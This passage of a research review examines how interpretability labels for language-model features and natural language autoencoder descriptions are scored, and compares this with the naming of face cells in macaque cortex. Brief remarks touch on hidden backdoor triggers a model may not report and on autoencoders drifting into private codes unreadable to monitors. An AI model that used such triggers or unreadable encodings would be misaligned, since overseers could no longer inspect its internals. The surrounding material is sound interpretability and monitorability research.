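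McCann's remedy, the discrimination score, begins by finding the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature in question, *f*. For each neighbour *g*, the researcher collects passages *t*⁺ that activate *f* but not *g*, and passages *t*⁻ that activate *g* but not *f*. The judge sees the label of *f* and estimates how likely each passage is to activate it. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the correct passage:

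S_disc(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

where J is the judge's estimate. If *f* is the feature for apologies that ask for forgiveness and *g* is the one for apologies meant to close a subject, the label "apologies" gives the judge no reason to prefer either passage. It will be right about half the time. A label that mentions forgiveness should do much better.

But averaging over neighbours can hide a low score against one of them. Suppose *f* has eight neighbours, and "apologies" scores 0.5 against the other apology feature but 0.9 against each of the other seven. The average is still 0.85. Anyone checking whether a label identifies a single feature should also look at the lowest score.

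McCann estimates the cost at about 32 times that of a detection score, assuming eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour. This looks too high, because those 32 pairs require 64 judgements, while each detection score that Paulo and colleagues priced used 100 passages. Finding the neighbours takes extra computation but no extra calls to the judge.

An alternative that takes less work is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. "Plural nouns", the most common label in McCann's set, would lose 99% of its score. This seems too crude, because it would penalize an accurate label that several layers share for good reason, while a trivial change of wording would avoid the penalty.

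McCann has not yet tried the discrimination score on real labels. A low score would need careful interpretation because the two features may be near-duplicates that differ only in noise, in which case no label could separate them. The difference may also be real but hard to put into words, which is the case that matters here. A researcher could begin to distinguish these two cases by showing people examples from each feature, without the labels, and asking them to sort new ones.

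### When the right answer is known, or there is none

Scores are easier to interpret when researchers already know what a unit does. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 small functions with known behavior. Some transform numbers or strings, and others imitate neurons that respond to a topic such as plants. Some have exceptions, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The labeler could be an agent, a language model that chose its own inputs, looked at the outputs and revised its description.

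The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions often captured the general behaviour but missed local details. The models were from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better. The researchers built the functions from parts they could describe in words or code, so a lack of words is not a good explanation for the failures. A bad label for a real feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no name.

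Even with known answers, the choice of counterexamples affects which errors a test catches. One test gives a judge the description and three pairs of inputs and outputs, only one of which comes from the function. For the capital function, the correct pair might be Germany and Berlin, and the two wrong pairs Germany and Europe, and ruby and red. A description that omitted the exception for Asia would still pass, because none of these pairs includes an Asian country.

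In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations, where there should have been little to find. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing results for the randomized version were about as good as those for the trained one. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

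The labels for the random networks could still be correct. A random network turns the same token into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "because", and the label "the word 'because'" would be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance, so judges did not reward just any plausible phrase. But the scores did not measure whether the feature reflected anything the network had learned.

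Heap and colleagues also found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Single-token features are among the easiest to name. Because the average score weights them the same as abstract features, researchers who choose an SAE by its score could get a dictionary that is easy to label but leaves out much of what the network learned.

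*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the reverse experiment, which used a fully trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs that were partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Average detection accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Labels for the restricted SAEs included "terms related to measurements and quantities". The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was still free to learn, so the result is less damaging than it sounds.

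Another version fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7, meaning the labeler had found a phrase that predicted new examples fairly well. The test used random passages as counterexamples, which probably raised the scores. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that an untrained SAE had a median detection score of 0.54, close to the 0.51 they got by giving features random labels. Their trained SAE scored 0.74.

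A familiar label with a fairly good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that concept. The random encoder also shows how nearest-word errors could arise, since a direction that matches no concept can still overlap with one enough for a labeler to give it that concept's name. The random encoder does not show that labelers prefer familiar words to correct ones, because a random direction may have no correct short description.

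### Attempts at repair

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that can give a feature several descriptions instead of one. It measures how diverse the descriptions are and how well each one fits the feature's activations. Earlier work had labelled one feature in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as having a single meaning, but it turned out to respond to several distinct concepts. The method should help with units that combine nameable patterns, but it could mislead when a feature has one meaning that lacks a name. For the invented feature that is active on numbers a reader could have worked out, the method might list "totals", "ages" and "percentages", and a researcher might conclude that the feature was a mixture.

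Better counterexamples address overly broad labels more directly. In 2023, OpenAI found that it could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels after seeing how the neuron responded to them. McCann cites more recent work by Ma and colleagues, who proposed testing labels on passages that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applied the same idea to human annotators, who saw a label and two similar texts and had to pick the one that activated the feature. They picked correctly more often with labels from the paper's own method.

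However, someone has to decide which passages count as similar. If they choose by topic, the test will catch labels that are too broad in topic but may miss a feature that depends on spelling, position or a distinction nobody thought of. McCann avoids some of this problem by taking counterexamples from neighbouring features, because the network's activity determines which features are close.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that the usual scores mix up the quality of the label with how interpretable the feature is. They propose measures that need no written description. A test of this kind could show a judge several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out, much as Hebart and colleagues did with objects.

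Such a test still depends on what the judge can recognise. A pattern that neither people nor language models notice would score badly with or without a label. But comparing the two scores would be a good way to find candidates for unfamiliar features. If a judge can reliably pick out a feature's examples without a label, and every label for it scores poorly, the pattern is recognisable but hard to put into a short phrase.

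### People and models as labelers

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Paulo and colleagues later found a much smaller difference. They compared human labels for 100 features with labels from three language models, all from 2024. These are the median scores:

| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
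| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

People did best on simulation, which scores predictions of how strongly each token activates the feature. On detection and fuzzing, they and the two larger models scored about the same. The comparison shows that the models were about as good as people at writing labels a judge could use, but not whether they made the same mistakes. Two labelers could have equal scores because they fail on different features, or because both settle on the same familiar word. A comparison between people and models also cannot detect a bias they share, and models trained on human text may well share this one.

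Comparing nameable and hard-to-name features that are active equally often and equally strongly would measure vocabulary bias directly, but none of the studies discussed here does this. The misnamed brass instruments are the closest evidence, but they are a few selected failures, and the instruments have ordinary names. To test for the bias properly, researchers could sort features by how much people agree on a name for their examples, as Zettersten and Lupyan did with colours. They could then keep only features whose examples a judge recognises equally well without a label, and see whether language models still label the nameable ones better.

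## What is lost when a whole activation is translated into text

The labels discussed so far each describe one feature. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs of text, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Free text avoids the limits of a fixed list of labels, and the quality of the rebuilt activation measures how much information got through. It isn't safe to infer, however, that the lost information has no words or that the text correctly describes the rest.

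### The round trip

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs built at Anthropic for several Claude models. Each NLA starts as two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, and then writes a description. The activation is inserted into the prompt where the numbers representing a token would normally go. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned transformation turns its activation at the end of the text into an estimate of the original.

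For an original activation **h** and a reconstruction **ĥ**, the error is

L = average ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, averaged over many activations. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts.

Plain copies of the model train badly because the verbalizer has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by training on examples. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

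Reinforcement learning then takes over, and the summaries are no longer needed. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns them back into activations, and training makes descriptions with small errors more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its starting style. Leaving out some details, the reward for a description *z* is

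reward = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² − β log(*p*(*z*) / *p*₀(*z*))

where *p*(*z*) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to the description, *p*₀(*z*) is the probability it gave after learning from the summaries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A description that has become 100 times more likely costs 4.6β, so it has to reduce the error by more than that to be worthwhile.

### What the unexplained part contains

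The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − average ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / average ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

Here **h̄** is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and four activations are equally common: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If "right" is reconstructed from its description as (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the other three reconstructions have the same squared error, the FVE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

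Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. The remaining 20–40% of unexplained variance does not measure how much of an activation is impossible to express in words, because training raised the FVE without any change in the vocabulary of English. In one run on the model Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so more training would probably explain some of the remaining variance.

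The length limit also matters, because descriptions of Claude's activations must be under 500 tokens, while the passages behind those activations can be longer. The process is also noisy, because the verbalizer samples its words at random and the reconstructor can produce an inaccurate activation from a good description.

Better evidence comes from a similar system that Sviatoslav Chalnev developed independently for the model Qwen3-8B. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) compares the system's descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. A probe identified the language of a text with 99.5% accuracy, while a language model that read the descriptions reached 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the language model's accuracy to 78.5%. In another test, Qwen3-8B had read a multiplication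 problem with a two-digit answer. A probe recovered the answer's first digit every time, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it. The system mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the answer.

At least some of what gets lost, such as languages and digits, is easy to put into words. But even an FVE close to 1 would not rule out the loss of a feature that no word fits. FVE weights each direction by how much the activation varies along it, not by how much it affects the model's output, so such a feature could have a large effect on the output and still account for very little variance.

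Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the model may be unable to report even though other methods can detect it. But a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, which English can already express. In that case, a failure to report it would show that the model lacks access to the information. To look for content that English has no words for, researchers would need to identify what is still missing once longer texts and further training stop helping, and then test whether people can recognise a pattern in it.

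### Private codes and borrowed phrases

The reconstruction error does not penalize unreadable text. The verbalizer and reconstructor could therefore develop a private code in which a nonsense string stands for a particular direction, or in which ordinary words have unusual meanings. Such a code might express unfamiliar features well, but people could not read it. In early runs without the starting summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE continued to rise.

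The finished NLAs show little sign of a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by having another language model rewrite them. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different activation, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. A few rewrites changed the reconstruction much more, though, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones from reading them.

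The summaries and the style penalty instead favour ordinary English, which could introduce vocabulary bias. The prompt for the summaries suggests kinds of features to consider, such as syntax, genre, tone and the direction of an argument, all of which have familiar names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through reinforcement learning. To describe an unfamiliar feature accurately, a verbalizer might need wording that was very unlikely at the start, and the penalty discourages such wording. Nobody seems to have measured the strength of this effect. One way to do so would be to vary β and check which descriptions change.

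Reinforcement learning can remove some of the wording a verbalizer learns from the summaries. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B after adding to every summary a sentence stating that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to write this sentence every time, but dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and the sentence used some of them without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes wording that doesn't help the reconstructor, but there is no similar pressure to remove false wording that does help.

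### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Zhang and Turner tested this by training an NLA from summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost matching the 0.70 of an NLA trained from normal summaries. A language model judged 0.7% of the claims in its descriptions to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's figure was 21% before reinforcement learning, so that training made its descriptions less accurate while improving its reconstructions.

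Part of the explanation may be that a few true details provide most of the information used for reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which is about the last token, and still obtained an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also carry information, because a false claim about exercise equipment still indicates that the text is about exercise.

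Researchers call these fluent but invented details confabulation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description conveyed that the text was about to give someone's real name, but it supplied several names, all wrong.

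Lek and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three open models, and unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the judging model counts claims. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

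The judge can only compare a description with the text the model read, so it might count a correct claim about what the model was computing as unsupported. That could not explain the invented names, but it does mean that these rates of unsupported claims don't exactly measure how many claims are false.

Lek and colleagues also point out that the reconstruction error can fail to reward useful information. In the example with four directions, suppose the description is only "horizontal", which rules out up and down. The reconstructor still has to choose a direction because its answer must have length 1. If it answers "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without any description, the same answer would have errors of 0, 2, 2 and 4 across the four possibilities, which also average 2. No other answer has a lower average error in either case, so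 the description doesn't reduce the error.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy falls halfway between right (1, 0) and up (0, 1), and the noise is weak enough to rule out left and down. Without a description, the best guess is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the best guess becomes (1, 0) and the error falls to zero. Across all noise levels, the reward for "horizontal" is about one bit.

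The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method. Accuracy is how often a language model correctly answers questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
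| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more reliable with little loss of accuracy, although they were slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a request. Most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues note that the new reward, like the old one, does not check claims against the text. The change could help with unfamiliar features in particular, though they did not test this. A short text can often narrow such a feature down without capturing it exactly, and Flow-NLA rewards descriptions that do so.

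### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can be specific enough to identify its activation and still be poor. Chalnev generated descriptions for 1,000 activations and turned each description back into an activation. The closest match among the originals was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Yet for a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mostly confirms that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good". Denamganaï cites this work as early evidence that reconstruction teaches a system to tell activations apart without teaching it to describe them.

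Denamganaï's own experiment separates these two abilities. It uses the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader, turning each candidate description into an activation and measuring how close it is to the original. In 40 conversations, the NLA's description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer reconstruction than a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. The reconstructor was more sensitive to changes in wording than to changes in fact. Changing a claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

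Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims made by the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model. If the original claim is false, there is no reason to expect it to beat another false claim. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. The test is worth repeating with only claims that the conversation confirms.

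Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the underlying argument without an experiment. They imagine a description saying that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second half explains what the activation does. If someone replaced the second half with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, and would not directly depend on whether the claim was true. Intervening on the activation could distinguish the two explanations, because they imply different effects on the output.

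This argument seems right about the score, and it applies to vocabulary bias. A familiar phrase that usually occurs in the same contexts as an unfamiliar feature could identify the activation well, so the NLA would receive a high score for a nearest-word error. But the argument does not show that the explanations are usually wrong, and there is some evidence that they follow the activation closely.

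Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations in the pattern "king − man + woman" and had Anthropic's four released NLAs describe the results. With activations taken at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected fourth word, such as "queen", in 80–87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% when the researchers kept only cases in which the third word on its own never led to the answer. No text had produced these combined activations, so the NLAs could not simply have been guessing a passage they had seen. However, every expected answer was an existing word, so the experiment shows that NLAs can find a familiar name when there is one but does not test whether they can describe a pattern that has none.

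### The developers' replies

The developers acknowledge that the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, recommends reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims and confirming any finding by other means. Anthropic has used them this way in safety audits of its models.

The advice about themes has some support. According to Zhang and Turner, claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true.

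Reading for themes protects against invented details, but it could make vocabulary bias worse. Themes are broad and usually have familiar names, so a reader who trusts only themes could miss what separates one apology feature from another. Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a verbalizer that lacks a better phrase may use the same approximate one at every token.

Confirming the descriptions by other methods is a stronger reply. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.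 In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers looked for training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and they found some.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the couplet experiment shows that the edited words point to a relevant activation, but that the change in the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, tests the explanation. They suggest reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly agree, since they also recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses. But neither procedure helps when the verbalizer never writes the explanation, which is the most likely outcome for a feature with no familiar description.

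### Concepts that take more than one token

Some other methods read an activation as a ranked list of single tokens, which causes a simpler vocabulary problem because one token may be only part of a concept's name. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent a black hole first. J-lens, which ranks tokens by how strongly an activation favours the model producing them later, put "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee".

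Their method, Concept Lens, takes tokens from such a list and has the model complete them into phrases that suit the passage. To get a direction for each phrase, it asks the model to remember the phrase, follows this with a neutral sentence about Paris being the capital of France, and records the activations during that sentence. It then subtracts what these activations have in common across phrases, compares the result with the original activation, and ranks phrases and single tokens together. In the example, "black hole" came first.

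Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a multi-token concept without naming it. On average across five models, the right phrase appeared in the top ten for 36.6% of sentences when Concept Lens started from J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a related method, R-lens. The figure for Template Lens, which chooses from a list of concepts prepared in advance, was 21.7%. Replacing one concept's direction with another's also shifted the models' answers in the expected way, so the directions have some effect on the models' behavior.

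Concept Lens missed the right phrase mainly because it did not propose it as a candidate. When the researchers added the phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of sentences, depending on the model and the starting method, compared with 23–62% when Concept Lens had to generate it. Concept Lens can recover "black hole" from "black", but it can only propose phrases that the model can complete from existing tokens. If no such phrase fit a feature, it would still rank the available ones, and readers could mistake the top phrase for the feature's name.

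## Neurons named after objects in the visual brain

Neuroscientists named single cells long before anyone labelled the units of a language model, and they have argued for decades about whether the names fit. The best-studied example is the "face cell", a neuron that fires more when an animal sees faces than when it sees the other objects in the experiment. Recent experiments have tested this name in several ways, including some that do not depend on words.

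### How a cell gets its name

Much of the research on face cells concerns the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. An experimenter places a fine electrode there, shows the monkey pictures from a few categories, such as faces, hands, fruit and tools, and counts how many electrical pulses, or spikes, a cell fires per second. If faces produce the strongest response, researchers call the cell a face cell. These cells tend to cluster in areas a few millimetres wide, called face patches.

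*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a number, the face selectivity index:

FSI = (r_f − r_nf) / (r_f + r_nf)

Here r_f is the cell's average firing rate for faces and r_nf is its average rate for other objects, both measured above the cell's background rate. A cell that fires at 30 spikes per second above background for faces and 10 above background for objects scores 0.5. The index can exceed 1 if the cell fires below its background rate for objects. It has the same form as the class selectivity score that DeepMind researchers used for units in image-recognition networks.

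The result depends on which pictures the experimenter shows. Suppose the same cell would fire at 60 spikes per second for an odd texture. If nobody shows the monkey that texture, the cell still scores 0.5 and still counts as a face cell. More pictures help, but nobody can show them all. Even a patch of eight by eight pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, as Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

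Olshausen developed this argument with David Field about V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Textbooks divide many V1 cells into "simple" cells, which respond to a bar of light in a particular position, and "complex" cells, which are less sensitive to the bar's exact position. Olshausen asks whether these categories are real or arise because researchers chose bars as stimuli.

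The choice of cells can also be biased. Electrodes pick up cells with large spikes most easily, and experimenters favour cells that fire often and react to the pictures. Olshausen estimates that researchers miss 5–10% of V1 cells because their spikes are small, 5–10% because they seem unresponsive and 50–60% because they rarely fire. He puts the share of adequately sampled cells at 40%, which he calls generous. (The title's 85% also accounts for how poorly the standard model predicts the sampled cells.) The neglected cells resemble the rare and "dead" features that many SAE studies leave out.

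Researchers at the Allen Institute later surveyed about 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, using a method that records many cells at once, including those with subtle responses. Fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About a third of the rest did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and the researchers said it was unclear what these cells were doing.

This doesn't show that a lack of words is to blame, because a researcher who tests a cell only with bars will name it after bars, even if English has a word for what the cell responds to most.

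### Images evolved to excite a cell

A "face cell" could be a neuron that represents the category of faces, or one that responds to visual features common in faces. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, a plain-language account of the work by Bardon and colleagues, explains the difference with an imaginary "tennis neuron". If this neuron represented the category of tennis, it would respond to rackets and balls but not to a lemon, which only looks like a tennis ball. If it responded to the ball and the lemon but not the racket, it would be responding to visual features instead.

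Earlier researchers had found that face cells also respond to clocks and round fruit, but more weakly than to faces, so these findings did not seriously challenge the idea that the cells represent a category. So Bardon and colleagues looked for images that excite a face cell as much as real faces do but that people don't see as faces.

They used XDream, an algorithm that searches for images that make a cell fire strongly, without a list of categories. A neural network first generates images of noise, and the monkey looks at them while an electrode records from the cell. XDream then selects the images that produced the most spikes, varies them to make a new generation, and repeats the process. The search is limited to images the network can produce, but these need not look like any real object.

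The main analysis covers 39 images evolved from face cells (index above 0.5) and 47 from non-face cells (index below zero). The evolved images excited the face cells about as much as photographs of faces did. One cell responded much more strongly to the evolved images, firing at 64 spikes per second for the last generation, compared with 26 for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and slightly less than its background rate for objects.

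Bardon and colleagues then ran six experiments to find out what people saw in the images. In the first, participants described each image in one word. The most common word for images from face cells was "monkey", which made up 14% of responses, whereas 86% of responses to photographs of chairs were "chair". This comparison exaggerates how strange the evolved images are, because people also disagreed on a word for photographs of faces. They wrote words like "woman", "man" and "girl" instead of "face", and the most common, "woman", made up only 21% of responses. Low agreement on a word therefore doesn't prove that an image has no familiar content.

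A better question is whether people described the evolved images in similar terms to faces. Bardon and colleagues measured this with a tree of word meanings, in which each branch divides a category into narrower ones:

similarity = 2 × depth of the narrowest shared category / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

The tree lists "woman" as a kind of person and "face" as a body part. They are six and seven levels deep, and their narrowest shared category, "physical entity", is only two levels deep, so their similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. "Woman" and "butterfly" score higher, at 0.57, because both are organisms. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared people's descriptions with what people had written about photographs of faces, rather than with the word "face".

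Descriptions of different face photographs had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another. Their similarity to descriptions of images from face cells was 0.43, about the same as their similarity to descriptions of other objects (0.42). On a second measure, based on the contexts in which words occur, the images from face cells were somewhat closer to faces than the objects were.

The table shows four of the other experiments. The second column of results is a check on the generator's unusual style, using images in which the generator reproduced photographs of faces as closely as it could. The last row measures how widely people's clicks were scattered when they had to click on "the mouth", where zero means everyone clicked in the same place.

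| Experiment | Face photographs | Faces redrawn by the generator | Evolved from face cells | Evolved from non-face cells | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "face" when it was among five options | 97% | Almost always | 44% | 27% | – |
| Said there was a face in the image | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Rated "faceness" from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Scatter of clicks on "the mouth" | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

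The remaining experiment did not use category names. People saw an evolved image with two photographs and chose the photograph that looked more similar to it. For images from face cells, they chose a face 68% of the time when one was available, and a dog 70% of the time. For images from non-face cells, they chose a face 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People can choose a photograph without finding it very similar, but the result suggests that images from face cells have more in common with faces than the yes-or-no answers imply.

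Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that are common in faces rather than to the category itself. They acknowledge that the cells came from monkeys but the viewers were human, so the monkeys may have seen faces where people did not. A group of cells could also represent the category even if no single cell does. The cells might still serve to detect faces, which researchers could test only by changing the cells' activity.

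The evolved images are strong evidence that the name does not always predict a cell's response, but a monkey would rarely see such extreme images outside a laboratory. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025), researchers showed monkeys 700 varied photographs, most without a prominent face. Recording sites in the face patches still responded most strongly to the photographs with prominent faces. In the four monkeys with electrodes in these patches, the gap between average responses to images with and without faces was 1.5 to 3.7 times the typical spread of responses. In a monkey with electrodes in V1, it was 0.15 times the spread. "Face cell" is therefore a useful name for predicting responses to ordinary scenes. As with detection scores, the label's measured accuracy depends on how hard researchers look for counterexamples.

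### Predicting face cells without showing faces

Face cells also respond to other objects, though more weakly. In 2023, Vinken, Prince and colleagues studied these responses in and around the face patches of macaques, using hundreds of objects, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. The responses varied by degrees, and they predicted how strongly each cell favoured faces. Features from image-recognition networks explained this relationship, but colour and simple shape properties did not.

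To make such a prediction, researchers first run an image through a network trained to recognise objects, which turns the image into a list of features **f**. They then look for weights **c** that predict the cell's response *r*:

*r* = **c** · **f**

A linear model predicts a cell's response by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If weights fitted only to its responses to objects also predict how the cell responds to faces, the cell doesn't seem to need a separate code for faces.

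A follow-up study from the same group, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), applied this method to objects in which people see a face. The cells' preference for these objects depended mainly on individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt or a round egg yolk, which did not have to be arranged like a face. A model fitted to images without real or illusory faces could still capture the preference.

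Naming the cells after roundness or dark spots may not be accurate either. The models predict a cell's response from a weighted mixture of many network features. That mixture may not have a name, in which case "roundness", like the object names, would only be the closest available word.

Context also affects how face-selective neurons respond, and neither "face" nor a list of features such as "round with dark spots" describes this well. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that these neurons also respond to the place where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else is there.

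### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

The strongest evidence for the old name appeared in March 2026. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested whether a face cell uses the same weights for faces as for objects. They recorded from three macaques and found 310 visually responsive cells in the face patch ML and 153 in the face patch AM. For each cell, they calculated one set of weights from its responses to 1,392 objects and another from its responses to as many as 1,525 faces.

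The main analysis included only the 151 ML cells for which the method could predict responses to both faces and objects. A cell's weights from faces were largely unrelated to its weights from objects, and neither set could explain the cell's responses to the other category.

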